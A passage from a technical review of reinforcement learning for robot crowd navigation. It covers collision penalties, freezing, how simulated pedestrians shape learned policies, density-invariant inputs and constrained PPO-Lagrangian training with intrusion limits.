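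A large penalty also makes the best policy harder to find. Suppose the direct route ends in a collision once in a hundred trips, and training compares the two routes on batches of 100 trips each. With the standard penalty, the direct route looks worse only if a batch contains eight or more collisions, which almost never happens. With a penalty of 2.5, two collisions are enough, so the detour looks better in 26 per cent of batches, although the direct route still has the higher expected return. Training then needs about 13 times as many trips to estimate the direct route's average return as precisely as with the standard penalty. PPO's critic can't remove this noise, because the robot's observations don't predict which trips will end in a collision.

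Early in training the problem is different, because a half-trained policy drives badly in every situation. If it hits somebody on 30 per cent of its attempts, trying to reach the goal returns an average of +0.34 with the standard penalty and −0.34 with the larger one. With the larger penalty, the quickest way to improve the return is to stop moving. Once the robot has stopped, it records few examples of successful driving to learn from. Van Der Meer and colleagues first train their policy to copy a planner that already reaches its goals, which should make the policy less likely to settle on standing still.

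Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) also warn in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* that large collision penalties can make a robot overcautious or cause it to freeze. They use this to motivate their own reward, but didn't test the claim by training policies with different penalties.

### Freezing and its two explanations

The term *freezing* is older than this use of reinforcement learning. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described freezing in planners that forecast where people will go and then search for a safe path. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

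When a planner forecasts each person's path separately, the forecasts become less certain with every second it looks ahead, and in a crowd the areas where people might be soon cover the whole floor. Several groups therefore tried to improve the individual forecasts or capped the uncertainty. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that this works only in sparse crowds. If a row of people walked shoulder to shoulder towards the robot, even exact forecasts of their paths would leave no opening. Real people would make room, but the planner's forecasts leave out how they respond to the robot. In one of Trautman's runs in a cafeteria, the robot drove into a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

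His remedy was to forecast the robot's path and everyone else's together, giving more probability to combinations in which they all make room for one another. He tested it over 488 runs in a dining hall at Caltech, where the density approached one person per square metre, about seven times that of the dense CrowdNav test. The full method did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control, while a planner without the cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the full method. So ignoring cooperation can make a robot dangerous as well as slow, since its evasive manoeuvres can lead to a collision.

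A robot may stand still even when its policy correctly estimates the risk of each move, including how people will respond, because the collision penalty gives waiting the highest return. In that case, lowering the penalty should get the robot moving in the same crowd. If the robot instead stands still because it doesn't account for people making room for it, a lower penalty only makes it push into gaps it predicts will be closed. The better fix is then a forecast that includes people's reactions.

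The simulator's assumptions and the reward can also combine to make a robot too cautious. If the robot is invisible to the simulated people during training, the policy learns that nobody makes room for it, which is true in the simulator. The more heavily the reward penalises collisions, the more hesitant this makes the robot around people who would make room.

Assuming that people will cooperate doesn't always prevent freezing. ORCA assumes that everyone does half of the avoiding, yet Zhang and colleagues found that it froze more often as they added people to a 3 m by 3 m arena. With 21 people, it reached the goal without a collision in 75 per cent of episodes, although it had everyone's exact position and velocity. ORCA treats its limits on velocity as absolute, and in a tight enough crowd no velocity satisfies all of them. A shield that overrides a policy's actions can freeze a robot for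 the same reason.

Van Der Meer and colleagues compared ten methods in nine cluttered scenarios and found that a current planner, DRA-MPPI, can freeze when its forecasts are uncertain. DRA-MPPI samples many possible paths and penalises each for its probability of collision. It kept more than 0.5 m from everybody for 93.5 per cent of its path, the best figure of the ten, but ran out of time in 18.5 per cent of episodes. When its forecasts became too uncertain, every sampled path had a high probability of collision. In a more open setting, its timeouts fell to 3.3 per cent. Keeping more distance doesn't have to mean more freezing. In the cluttered scenarios, for example, the same kind of planner without the collision penalty came closer to people and timed out more often, in 26.5 per cent of episodes.

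### What an average return hides

Training maximises the expected return, which is an average over episodes, so many small gains can outweigh a few serious harms. In the example above, a policy that always makes the detour has an expected return of 0.531, compared with 0.548 for one that always drives straight on and hits somebody on 5 per cent of trips, or 50 people in a thousand trips. Because training compares policies only by expected return, it favours the second policy.

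The reward also determines how much each harm counts relative to the others. In this example, a collision lowers the total reward by 0.84, including the lost reward for arriving, and each second at a gap of 0.1 m lowers it by 0.05. One collision therefore counts as much as about 17 one-second passes at that distance. Van Der Meer and colleagues make a similar choice explicitly by penalising hitting a person ten times as heavily as hitting an obstacle. Their three policies hit obstacles in about 2 per cent of episodes in the cluttered scenarios and people in at most 0.3 per cent. The penalties would lead us to expect this difference, but the simulated people in these tests, unlike the obstacles, could also step aside.

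Expected return does not show how harm is distributed across trips. A policy that comes slightly too close to people on every trip can have the same expected return as one that behaves perfectly on most trips and terribly on a few. Conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes, is one way to tell the two policies apart.

High benchmark scores can also hide unsafe behaviour. Zhou and colleagues point out that a policy with a success rate above 90 per cent can still do damage, because rare collisions add up over long use. A robot that makes 100 trips a day with a collision rate of 1 per cent per trip hits somebody about once a day. Tests usually have too few episodes to rule out such rare collisions. Chen and colleagues' best policy had no collisions in 500 episodes, but a policy with a true collision rate of 0.6 per cent would also have none in about 5 per cent of 500-episode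 tests.

The definition of success can also hide collisions. Zhang and colleagues' simulator lets an episode continue after a collision. With 21 people in the arena, their policy reached its goal in more than 98 per cent of episodes, but it reached the goal without touching anyone in only 86 per cent.

To compare methods more fairly, Zhou and colleagues combine five scores into one index, with weights of 0.40 for safety, 0.25 for success, 0.15 for comfort, 0.12 for smoothness and 0.08 for efficiency. Because the index is a weighted sum, a five-point gain in efficiency offsets a one-point loss in safety, even though they describe the weighting as putting safety first.

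### What a distance penalty doesn't measure

The distance penalty used so far is only a rough measure of the harm the designer wants to prevent. Kapoor and colleagues object that most rewards in this field take account only of people's positions, which suits collision avoidance better than social navigation. A circular zone around each person misses several things.

- **Direction of approach.** The penalty is the same in front of a person and behind them.
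- **Speed.** At a combined speed of 2 m/s, a robot and a walker close a gap of 0.2 m in a tenth of a second, less than half a time step. The penalty starts when it is too late for either of them to react, and a fast pass costs less than a slow one because it is over sooner.
- **Groups.** Two people are talking with 1 m between their bodies. A robot 0.4 m wide that drives through the middle leaves 0.3 m on each side and pays nothing.
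- **Right of way.** A robot that cuts in front of a walker with 0.3 m to spare also pays nothing, while waiting to pass behind would cost it a second. If the walker brakes to keep the gap open, the penalty stays at zero because of the walker's effort.
- **Differences between people.** A fixed radius treats somebody who needs more room the same as everybody else.

*Socially Integrated Navigation* (Flögel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives each simulated person an individual personal space, which the robot can't observe directly and has to infer from how that person moves. The robot loses reward for entering that space and for moving at a different speed from the people nearby. In simulation, this robot navigated more efficiently and disturbed others less than one that used a fixed distance.

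Flögel and colleagues also review earlier work, including a 2017 reward by Yu Fan Chen and co-workers that teaches a robot to pass, overtake and cross on the customary side. That reward addresses right of way, but only as one more term in the sum, and they note that the robot departs from the rule when keeping to it would take too long. Adding a term for a missing courtesy penalises the robot for ignoring it, but the robot will still do so when the gain from the other terms is large enough.

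### Changing one weight moves other behaviour

Each break-even point depends on several weights, so designers can't tune the weights separately. If a robot freezes too often and the designer doubles the reward for arriving, the detour in the example loses 0.118 instead of 0.059. The robot becomes more willing to move, as intended, but it will also spend more than two seconds at a gap of 0.1 m to save one second, compared with little more than one before the change.

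Raising the closeness penalty can make a collision more attractive, because a collision ends the episode and so prevents further penalties. Under the standard reward, if a robot has no prospect of reaching its goal and would otherwise spend more than about 7 s at 0.1 m from someone, it loses less reward by hitting them. With a closeness penalty ten times larger, the threshold falls to half a second. The Farama Foundation's documentation for highway-env, a driving simulator, forbids negative rewards because they may lead an agent to crash early if it can't find a satisfactory way to continue.

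The robot's behaviour also depends on how the reward combines penalties for several people. The standard penalty counts only the nearest person, so squeezing between two people at 0.1 m incurs no more penalty than passing one person at that distance. If the designer adds up everyone's penalties instead, the total grows with the crowd and can outweigh the reward for arriving. Flögel and colleagues average the penalties over the people within a set radius, which keeps the total steady. With equal weights, however, intruding on one person in a group of ten incurs only a tenth of the penalty that it would if that person were alone.

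Zhang and colleagues add up the penalties but scale the sum down as more people come near. They used this scaled sum in a potential-based term and compared it with the same term unscaled and with no such term. All three policies trained with 11 to 16 people. With 21 people, the scaled version reached the goal without a collision in 86 per cent of episodes, compared with 80 per cent for each of the other two. With up to 15 people, the three were within about 4 percentage points of each other. The lead with 21 people is about twice its standard error over five training runs, so it is probably real but not firmly established.

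A reward term that seems unrelated to distance can still affect it. Zhou and colleagues rewarded smoother paths and report gains in safety and success, but a small loss in comfort.

### Would better weights be enough?

A defender of shaped rewards can accept all of this and reply that it calls for better rewards, not a different method. The calculation shows that doubling the closeness penalty would make the one-second detour a better choice than a second at 0.1 m, however near the goal is. Terms for speed, facing direction and groups can account for factors the distance penalty leaves out, and some have increased the robot's clearance in tests. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that a well-chosen term can also help in crowds denser than those in training.

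How often the robot incurs a fixed penalty depends on the crowd. With the doubled penalty, a second spent 0.1 m from someone reduces the reward by 0.1. If the crowd gets thicker and the way round takes three extra seconds, the detour reduces it by 0.16, so the robot squeezes past again. Detours are longest in dense crowds, so the robot intrudes most where people have the least room to move away. A designer can choose weights to suit a crowd known in advance, but the crowd in a station hall changes every hour.

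Experiments could show whether this matters in practice. A fair test would train policies with many combinations of weights in one kind of crowd and pick the combination that best meets a stated target, such as a maximum share of time spent intruding. It would then measure that policy, unchanged, in denser crowds, among people who follow a different walking rule, and with people who do and don't react to the robot. If the policy met the target throughout, tuning the weights would be enough. If every new crowd needed new weights, the designer would do better to limit intrusion directly. The test should also include a policy trained with such a limit, using the same network, the same information about people and the same number of tuning runs.

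The test would also need about 23,000 episodes for each policy to distinguish a collision rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.2 per cent with reasonable confidence. Most CrowdNav papers use 500 to 1,250.

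## What a policy learns from simulated pedestrians and where it fails

What a robot learns also depends on how the simulated people around it behave during training. With the same network and reward, it learns to drive differently depending on whether those people make room for it or ignore it.

### How people who step aside teach a robot to push

ORCA is meant to split the change in velocity needed to avoid a collision equally between two agents. If a robot drives straight at a walker who follows ORCA and the robot doesn't change its velocity, the walker makes half of the needed change at the first step, then half of what remains at each later step. If the total change needed stays the same, the walker has made 15/16 of it after four steps, or one second with steps of 0.25 s.

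When the walker steps aside, the robot collects its full progress reward and probably incurs little or no closeness penalty, so PPO makes this move more probable. The reward leaves out the walker's detour, so a route that pushes people aside scores higher than one that goes around them, even though no term rewards the robot for making people move. Among people who always make way, the risk of driving on can stay well below about 2 per cent, the level at which a one-second detour becomes worthwhile under Liu and colleagues' reward.

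In a simulator where everyone reacts to the robot, a policy also earns no more reward for checking whether people have noticed the robot than for acting as if they have.

Liu's group gave this reason for hiding the robot from the simulated people as early as 2020, in *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In *Learning Crowd Behaviors in Navigation with Attention-based Spatial-Temporal Graphs* (2024), Zhou and Garcke add that simulated people overreact to a visible robot, which teaches the robot to head too directly for the goal and pass too close to people. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) also hides the robot.

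### Swapping the crowds

Yao and colleagues measured the effect of this choice. They trained three SoNIC policies with an invisible robot and three with a visible one, then tested each policy for 1,250 episodes in each setting. The table gives the collision rates.

| Test setting | Trained with invisible robot | Trained with visible robot |
|---|---|---|
| People ignore the robot | 2.93% | 49.52% |
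| People react to the robot | 0.08% | 0.93% |

A developer who tested the visible-trained policies only among people who react would see a 99 per cent success rate, but the same policies hit somebody in half of episodes among people who don't react. All of their failures in both settings were collisions, not timeouts. The three training runs gave nearly the same result, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so this wasn't one unlucky policy. Even the ORCA robot collided in only 28 per cent of episodes among people who don't react, so the learned policies apparently relied on people to do more than half of the avoiding.

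The bottom row is more surprising, because the policies trained with an invisible robot did better even in the setting that was new to them. They collided in 3 of 3,750 episodes, while those trained with a visible robot collided in 35. One possible reason is that a walker with neighbours on both sides sometimes has no room to step aside, even if the simulator programs it to do so. But results varied between the visible-trained policies by almost as much as this gap, so the gap is less certain than the one in the top row. Yao and colleagues print the same figures in their 2025 follow-up, so the two papers report one experiment.

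Training constrained all six policies by holding their average intrusion into people's space to a limit. The limit didn't prevent the collisions because it applies to the average over simulated episodes. Walkers who step aside keep the measured intrusion low, so a robot can drive at them and stay within its limit. SoNIC counts intrusions into the zones around each person's current position and first two forecast positions, so it may count none if the walker swerves before the robot enters those zones. A penalty on distance has the same weakness. After training, nothing adjusts the policy if real people step aside less readily.

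A second group has since found the same pattern. In *Learning When to Adapt*, Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) trained GenSafeNav, the constrained policy from Yao and colleagues' 2025 paper, among people who react. The policy then collided in 40.48 per cent of episodes when tested among people who don't react, and in 17.60 per cent when half the crowd reacted. That mixed crowd is probably closer to a station hall, where some people are looking at their phones. The replication isn't fully independent, since it uses the same network, reward and cost limit.

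### What it costs to assume that nobody will make way

Training with an invisible robot has a drawback too. In Santjoko and colleagues' tests among people who react to the robot, the policy trained without cooperation never collided, but it travelled 16.19 m per trip and took 5.5 seconds longer than the policy trained among reactive people, which travelled 10.66 m. Its paths were almost as long as in a crowd that ignored it (16.52 m), so it made hardly any use of the room people gave it.

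The tight limit on intrusion probably accounts for much of the extra distance in these detours. Training among people who ignore the robot can't fully explain it, because CrowdNav++ was also trained that way, but without a limit on intrusion, and needed only 11.83 m in the reacting crowd. It also collided in 5.44 per cent of episodes.

Flögel and colleagues deliberately ran no tests in which the robot was invisible to the simulated people. They want a robot to adapt to people as people adapt to each other, which it can't learn from people who don't respond. Each person in their simulator has a hidden personal space that extends up to 0.8 m. In 100 episodes where these spaces differed between people, a robot that kept a fixed distance of 0.2 m violated somebody's space 197 times. Adding a three-second memory of people's movements shortened this robot's paths from 25 to 11 per cent above the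 ideal length, but its violations rose to 632. Their own robot, which also has the memory but loses reward for entering each person's actual space, had 34 violations and paths 14 per cent above the ideal.

These figures fit the earlier account of pushing. Better information about how people move helped the fixed-distance robot take shorter routes at their expense, because its reward didn't include their discomfort. Adding that discomfort to the reward removed most of the problem, at least among people who cooperate. Flögel and colleagues concede that their robot can't adapt to people who don't cooperate.

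Some researchers use both crowds that react to the robot and crowds that don't. Vaglio and colleagues train with people who are unaware of the robot and test with people who react to it. This is easier than the reverse by Yao and colleagues' figures, and a test with people who react can't show how the robot copes with someone who hasn't seen it. *HiCrowd* (2026) tests a planner among ORCA walkers, who react, and among recorded pedestrians, whose paths can't change. The recordings show whether a robot can reach its goal without anyone changing course, and they resemble the situation of a small robot that people overlook.

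### Estimating who will make way

Santjoko and colleagues try to get short paths without relying on people who won't cooperate. They first train a cautious policy with weights $\theta_0$ among people who ignore the robot. They then freeze those weights and train a set of changes, $\Delta\theta$, among people who react. While the robot drives, a second network looks at each person's recent movements and estimates the probability $b_i$ that this person is reacting to the robot. The robot uses the weights

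$$\theta=\theta_0+\kappa\,\Delta\theta,\qquad \kappa\approx\frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is larger for people who are close and in front. For example, a person 1 m straight ahead has a weight of 0.8 and a person 4 m straight ahead a weight of 0.2. If the nearer one is certainly ignoring the robot and the farther one is certainly reacting, κ is 0.2 and the robot stays close to its cautious policy.

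The table compares this method, RCRA, with GenSafeNav after three kinds of training. Each cell gives the collision rate and the average path length of successful trips.

| Policy | Nobody reacts | Everybody reacts | Half react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained where nobody reacts | 2.80%, 16.5 m | 0.00%, 16.2 m | 1.36%, 16.6 m |
| Trained where everybody reacts | 40.48%, 11.6 m | 0.80%, 10.7 m | 17.60%, 11.3 m |
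| Trained in varied crowds | 7.84%, 15.1 m | 0.16%, 13.9 m | 3.20%, 14.6 m |
| RCRA | 4.48%, 15.8 m | 0.72%, 11.0 m | 3.92%, 13.6 m |

RCRA works best when everybody reacts. Its paths are then a third shorter than the cautious policy's, and it rarely collides. When only half the crowd reacts, its paths are 3 m shorter than the cautious policy's, but it collides almost three times as often. A policy trained in varied crowds, with no estimate of who is reacting, collided less often than RCRA in this crowd and in two other mixed ones, one where reacting and non-reacting people stood in separate areas and one where people switched between reacting and not reacting. Its paths were 0.5 to 1.7 m longer than RCRA's.

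The estimates are right about 85 per cent of the time. Misclassifying a reacting pedestrian as one who ignores the robot causes a needless detour, while the opposite error may cause a collision. Using the true labels raised RCRA's average success rate over all the crowds only from 96.05 to 97.10 per cent, still below the cautious policy's 98.35. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) also sorts pedestrians into cooperative and non-cooperative, but uses these labels in a planner that learns how far ahead to look.

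A policy can learn that people will step aside without learning whether it should make them do so. *SACSoN* (2023) trains a robot to minimise its *counterfactual perturbation* of people, the difference between what a person does and what they would have done if the robot hadn't been there. A person's detour therefore counts against the robot even if the two never come close. A policy can't learn this in a simulation where the robot is invisible to pedestrians, because its effect on them is always zero. *SACSoN* instead uses recordings of a real robot among bystanders indoors. The method's main weakness is that nobody can observe what a person would have done without the robot, so a model has to estimate it.

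### Pedestrians who depart from the model

A policy can also encounter people walking in ways that the simulator never produced. In *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024) made three changes to SARL, the attention policy from Changan Chen and colleagues.

They started with the training crowd. Each simulated person gets a deviation value ρ, and moves at each step with velocity

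$$a=(1-\rho)\,a_{\text{ORCA}}+\rho\,a_{\text{random}}.$$

A simulated pedestrian with ρ = 0 follows ORCA exactly, and one with ρ = 0.5 moves half at random. Starting with such erratic pedestrians made learning difficult, so Pohland and colleagues began with plain ORCA and raised the maximum ρ in stages to 0.5 over 12,000 episodes.

They then trained a separate network to estimate each person's ρ from recent speeds and accelerations, and fed the estimate to the policy. Finally, they changed the reward so that the closeness penalty begins at a gap of 0.2 + ρ metres. To avoid the penalty, the robot has to keep 0.2 m from a predictable person and 0.7 m from one with ρ = 0.5.

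The much-quoted 82 per cent reduction in collisions compared with the original SARL comes from 100 random scenarios with up to 20 pedestrians, each of whom followed ORCA, followed CADRL or walked in a straight line without avoiding anybody. The total number of collisions fell from 153 to 28, but one trip can include several. The share of trips with at least one collision fell less, from 26 to 11 per cent. That is still a clear improvement, and average travel time hardly changed.

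| Policy | Trips with a collision | Total collisions | Time in personal space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SARL | 26% | 153 | 17.0% |
| + erratic pedestrians in training | 13% | 39 | 13.5% |
| + estimate of ρ as input | 20% | 84 | 13.1% |
| + reward that depends on ρ | 11% | 28 | 10.8% |

Most of the drop in collisions came from the first change alone. Adding the estimate without changing the reward made things worse, perhaps because the policy learned patterns specific to the artificial noise. With only 100 scenarios, the difference between 13 and 11 per cent of trips could easily be due to chance. The full method's advantage over noisy training is clearer in courtesy. In the worst tenth of trips, the robot spent 31 per cent of its time in someone's personal space, compared with 39 per cent after noisy training alone and 48 per cent for the original policy.

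Pohland and colleagues also tested whether a well-chosen fixed distance would work as well as one that varies from person to person. When people moved partly at random, policies with a fixed distance above 0.1 m often ran out of time, and the policy with a fixed distance of 0.1 m did well only while the random deviations were small. Varying the distance avoided this trade-off. It can't help in a narrow passage, where the robot has no room to keep the larger distance, and Pohland and colleagues suggest that changing speed might work better there.

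### Crowds denser than in training

A policy can fail in a denser crowd even if each person walks as before. Zhang and colleagues trace this partly to how the network receives its input. Many networks need an input of fixed length, so designers reserve a slot for each possible person and fill the unused slots with a constant. Standard training software then subtracts each input's running mean and divides by its running spread. If a slot held the same constant throughout training, its spread is close to zero, and the first real person to occupy it produces an extreme value far outside the range used in training. Attention networks don't need such slots, but Zhang and colleagues argue that many distant people can reduce the weight given to the few who matter.

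The *density-invariant encoding* sorts people by distance and describes only the nearest ones, up to a fixed cap. The first slot always holds the closest person, and slots that were empty in training stay empty in larger crowds. A few bounded numbers summarize the rest of the crowd, including the number of people within certain distances and their average motion relative to the robot.

The second problem is the size of the social penalty. In an evenly spread crowd with ρ people per square metre (ρ now being the density), about $\rho\pi r^2$ of them are within distance $r$. Between the thinnest and the densest crowd in these tests, the number within 1 m rises from about 4 to about 7, and a penalty summed over neighbours grows with it. Zhang and colleagues' scaled term counteracts this with the potential

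$$\Phi=-w_g d_{\text{goal}}-\eta(n)\,(w_I C_I+w_P C_P),$$

where $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the distance to the goal, $C_I$ and $C_P$ are the summed penalties for being in people's intimate and personal zones, and the $w$'s are fixed weights. The factor $\eta(n)$ shrinks as the number of people nearby, $n$, grows. The robot receives $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, multiplied by a weight that changes gradually during training. Zhang and colleagues describe this potential-based term as a training aid and don't claim that it leaves the best policy unchanged, because the robot observes only part of the state that Φ uses.

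With 21 people in the arena, five more than the maximum in training, the density reached 2.33 people per square metre, about 17 times that of the usual CrowdNav test. The table gives the share of episodes, out of 500 per cell, in which the robot reached its goal without touching anyone.

| Method | 11 people | 15 people | 17 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 86.4% |
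| Recurrent network, similar input | 91.2% | 85.8% | 83.6% | 74.8% |
| ORCA | 95.2% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 74.8% |
| Social force | 42.6% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 29.0% |
| SARL | 47.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 9.8% |
| DS-RNN | 43.6% | 36.2% | 28.2% | 12.0% |

Their robot was almost stationary in less than 1 per cent of time steps at every crowd density. SARL and DS-RNN, an earlier recurrent policy from Liu's group, collided often and, like ORCA, froze more in denser crowds.

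The lead of more than 60 points over SARL and DS-RNN is weak evidence of how well the policy copes with denser crowds, because both baselines already failed in more than half of the episodes with 11 people, a crowd size they had trained on. Zhang and colleagues had retrained both with PPO, whereas SARL originally learned by a different method and started by imitating ORCA. A better comparison is with Zhang and colleagues' own network without the social term, which the version with the scaled term beat by only about 7 points.

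The encoding matters far more. Without the cap on the number of people described, success was the same up to 15 people, then fell to 25.4 per cent with 17 and 2.0 per cent with 21. One person more than the training maximum was enough to make the policy fail. Without sorting by distance, the success rate was only 39 per cent even with 11 people. A designer who saw the uncapped policy fail in a busy hall might adjust the penalties even though the input caused the failure.

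Zhang and colleagues varied the number of pedestrians but not whether they react to the robot. They say only that a rule-based controller moves the pedestrians, but ORCA's results suggest that the pedestrians make way. The robot using ORCA succeeded in 95 per cent of episodes with 11 people in 9 square metres, compared with 68 per cent in SoNIC's much sparser crowd, where people ignored it. If Zhang's pedestrians do make way, the 86 per cent applies to dense crowds that cooperate, and the policy could do much worse in a packed corridor where people haven't noticed the robot.

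## Constrained learning: a limit on intrusion in place of a price

A designer who uses a shaped reward has to guess the penalty for crowding people, train a policy, measure how much it intrudes, and guess again. In constrained learning, the designer instead states how much intrusion is acceptable, and the training program adjusts the penalty until the policy meets that limit.

### The constrained problem

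The task described so far, with its states, actions and rewards, is a *Markov decision process*. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost $c_t$ at each step, which the simulator records separately from the reward, and a limit $b$ on the total. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le b,$$

where $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy π and $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost per episode. A task can also have several costs, each with its own limit.

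Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained learning as the standard way to specify safety in reinforcement learning. They argue that a designer can't work out before training which penalty weight will produce a given level of safety.

In SoNIC, the cost at each step is 2.5 times the robot's deepest intrusion in metres. The limit is 0.4, which allows an average of 0.16 m of intrusion per episode, summed over its steps. This is tight. A robot that spends one second 0.15 m from somebody is 0.1 m inside the 0.25 m zone for four steps, which adds up to 0.4 m, or two and a half times the average allowance.

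Yao and colleagues write the constraint as an equality instead of an upper limit. This makes no difference for a robot that would gain reward by intruding more, because its best policy intrudes as much as the limit allows.

To solve the problem, combine reward and cost in a single function, the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-b\big),\qquad \lambda\ge0.$$

The number λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. This function helps because, for a fixed policy, its minimum over λ depends on whether the policy stays within its limit. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and increasing λ lowers $L$ without bound. If the policy is within the limit, $L$ is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the expected return. The policy with the highest minimum therefore solves the constrained problem.

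Training reverses the order, first searching for the best policy at the current λ and then adjusting λ. Both orders give the same answer if some policy stays strictly below the limit and the robot may choose at random between actions, although a neural network only approximates this ideal.

For a fixed λ, the term $\lambda b$ is constant, so the best policy maximises $J_R-\lambda J_C$. Raising λ by one unit changes $L$ by $b-J_C$. Since λ is chosen to make $L$ small, it should rise when $J_C$ is above the limit $b$ and fall when $J_C$ is below it.

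### PPO-Lagrangian step by step

PPO-Lagrangian applies this idea to PPO. Ray and colleagues used it as a baseline in their benchmark, and Yao and colleagues used it for SoNIC. Each round has five steps.

1. Run the current policy in the simulators and record the reward and the cost of every step separately.
2. Train two critics. One estimates the return that the policy will earn from each state, and the other estimates the cost that it will still run up.
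3. Calculate two advantages for each recorded action: the usual one for reward, $\hat A_R$, and one for cost, $\hat A_C$, which is positive if the action led to more intrusion than usual. Combine them as
$$\hat A=\frac{\hat A_R-\lambda\hat A_C}{1+\lambda}.$$
4. Change the policy with PPO's clipped objective, using the combined advantage in place of the usual one.
5. Average the total cost of recent episodes, $\bar C$, and update the multiplier with a learning rate η:
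$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\bar C-b)\big).$$

For example, suppose cutting through a gap has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 1. With λ = 0.1, the combined advantage is +0.36, so PPO makes the move more probable. With λ = 1, it is −0.25, so PPO makes it less probable. The sign changes at λ = 0.5.

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates a similar size as λ grows. It turns the two advantages into a weighted average, with a weight on cost of 9 per cent at λ = 0.1 and 90 per cent at λ = 9.

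SoNIC starts with λ = 0.1 and uses a learning rate of 0.0016. Assume that the policy's mean cost early in training is 1.2, which corresponds to 0.48 m of intrusion per episode. The next value is

$$\lambda=0.1+0.0016\times(1.2-0.4)=0.10128.$$

This hardly changes the next policy update, because the weight on cost rises only from 9.1 to 9.2 per cent. If the mean cost stayed at 1.2, λ would take about 700 updates to reach 1. Yao and colleagues use 128 simulators and a batch size of 32. If that means 32 steps from each simulator, a full run has about 4,900 updates, so λ would reach 1 about a seventh of the way through training. They describe the update to λ as gradient descent but don't name an optimiser. With Adam, a common optimiser that rescales its steps, the first change in λ would be about 0.0016 however far the cost was above the limit.

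After training, the robot needs only the policy network, not the critics or λ, so a constrained policy takes no longer to choose an action than an unconstrained one of the same size.

### What differs from a fixed penalty

If the designer holds λ fixed, the constrained method reduces to a shaped reward. With λ = 0.1, maximising $J_R-\lambda J_C$ means maximising the usual reward minus 0.25 for each metre of intrusion at each step. The constrained method differs from reward shaping only in how it finds that weight.

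In the earlier example, squeezing past somebody was worth 0.590 and a one-second detour 0.531. If we leave out the closeness penalty, give each squeeze a cost of 1 and each detour a cost of 0, and limit the average cost to 0.25, the best policy squeezes past on a quarter of the trips, for an average return of 0.546. If we replace the limit with a penalty λ on each squeeze, the best policy always squeezes past when λ is below 0.059 and never does when λ is above 0.059. The mixture is among the best policies only at λ = 0.059, where the two routes tie.

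In the thicker crowd from the same example, where the detour loses 0.160, a fixed penalty of 0.1 is too small to make the robot take the detour. Constrained training there would raise λ to 0.160 and keep the share at a quarter. The designer no longer has to find a new weight for each crowd, but still has to train the robot in each one, because λ stops changing when training ends.

Real trips differ, so a trained policy doesn't need to choose its route at random. It can intrude on the trips where a detour would lose the most reward and take the detour on the rest. This uses the allowance efficiently in terms of reward, but it doesn't account for how much each person minds.

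The weight also changes during training. SoNIC's λ starts low and rises gradually, so the robot can learn to drive before the penalty is heavy enough to make it learn to stand still. A designer could use the final λ as a fixed penalty and retrain from scratch. In theory the best policy would be the same apart from ties, but PPO might not find it, because the full penalty would apply from the first episode.

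The designer still has to choose some numbers, including the factor of 2.5 in SoNIC's cost. This factor does not affect the constrained problem as long as the limit changes in proportion, but it works as a second learning rate. If Yao and colleagues doubled both the factor and the limit, λ would settle at half its value and the penalty per metre would be the same. During training, however, the penalty per metre would change about four times as fast, because the excess over the limit and the effect of each unit of λ would both double.

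### Choosing what to count

The designer most wants to prevent collisions, so the obvious cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. This makes the limit easy to interpret, since 0.03 allows a collision in 3 per cent of episodes. But when Yao and colleagues trained a version of SoNIC this way, it was no safer than their policy without a constraint.

They attribute this to sparse feedback. A collision produces one signal, at the end of the episode, although the mistake may have been a turn into a closing gap several seconds earlier. The cost critic has to learn from these rare events which earlier actions mattered. Intrusion gives a signal at every step inside a zone, and the signal grows as the robot goes deeper, so the critic can learn that backing out halfway is better than driving on.

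The collision count is also a noisy signal for adjusting λ. A policy with a true collision rate of 3 per cent averages three collisions in 100 episodes, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The multiplier would rise after a batch with five collisions and fall after a batch with one, even if the policy hadn't changed. The average intrusion is steadier because nearly every episode in a dense crowd includes some close approach.

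Yao and colleagues call the switch from collisions to intrusion *spatial relaxation*, because it tolerates small intrusions to make the problem easier to solve. The limit no longer refers to collisions, so a designer who needs a collision rate below 1 per cent can't calculate which intrusion limit will achieve it, and has to train and test several. The designer is therefore back to the trial and error that constrained learning was meant to remove, though a limit in metres is still easier to interpret than a penalty weight.

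Methods also differ in how they calculate the cost of intrusion. SoNIC counts only the deepest intrusion at each step, much as the standard penalty counts only the nearest person. It adds up these depths over steps, so the amount of intrusion the limit allows also depends on step length. Halving the step length would roughly double the total for the same pass. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost of 1 to every step in which a robot is closer to an obstacle than a set danger distance. Its limit can easily be read as a number of steps, but a near miss adds no more to the cost than a step just inside the danger distance.

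Ray and colleagues discuss the objection to constraints that a designer who can write a bad reward can also write a bad cost. They reply that designers can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards, and they expect a rule such as not striking people to carry over between tasks better than a reward does. That seems plausible for collisions, but a rule about courtesy is less likely to carry over, because the right distance to keep from people differs between a station hall and a hospital corridor. A cost based only on distance also doesn't account for factors such as groups and right of way, which a distance penalty misses too.

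### What stays in the reward

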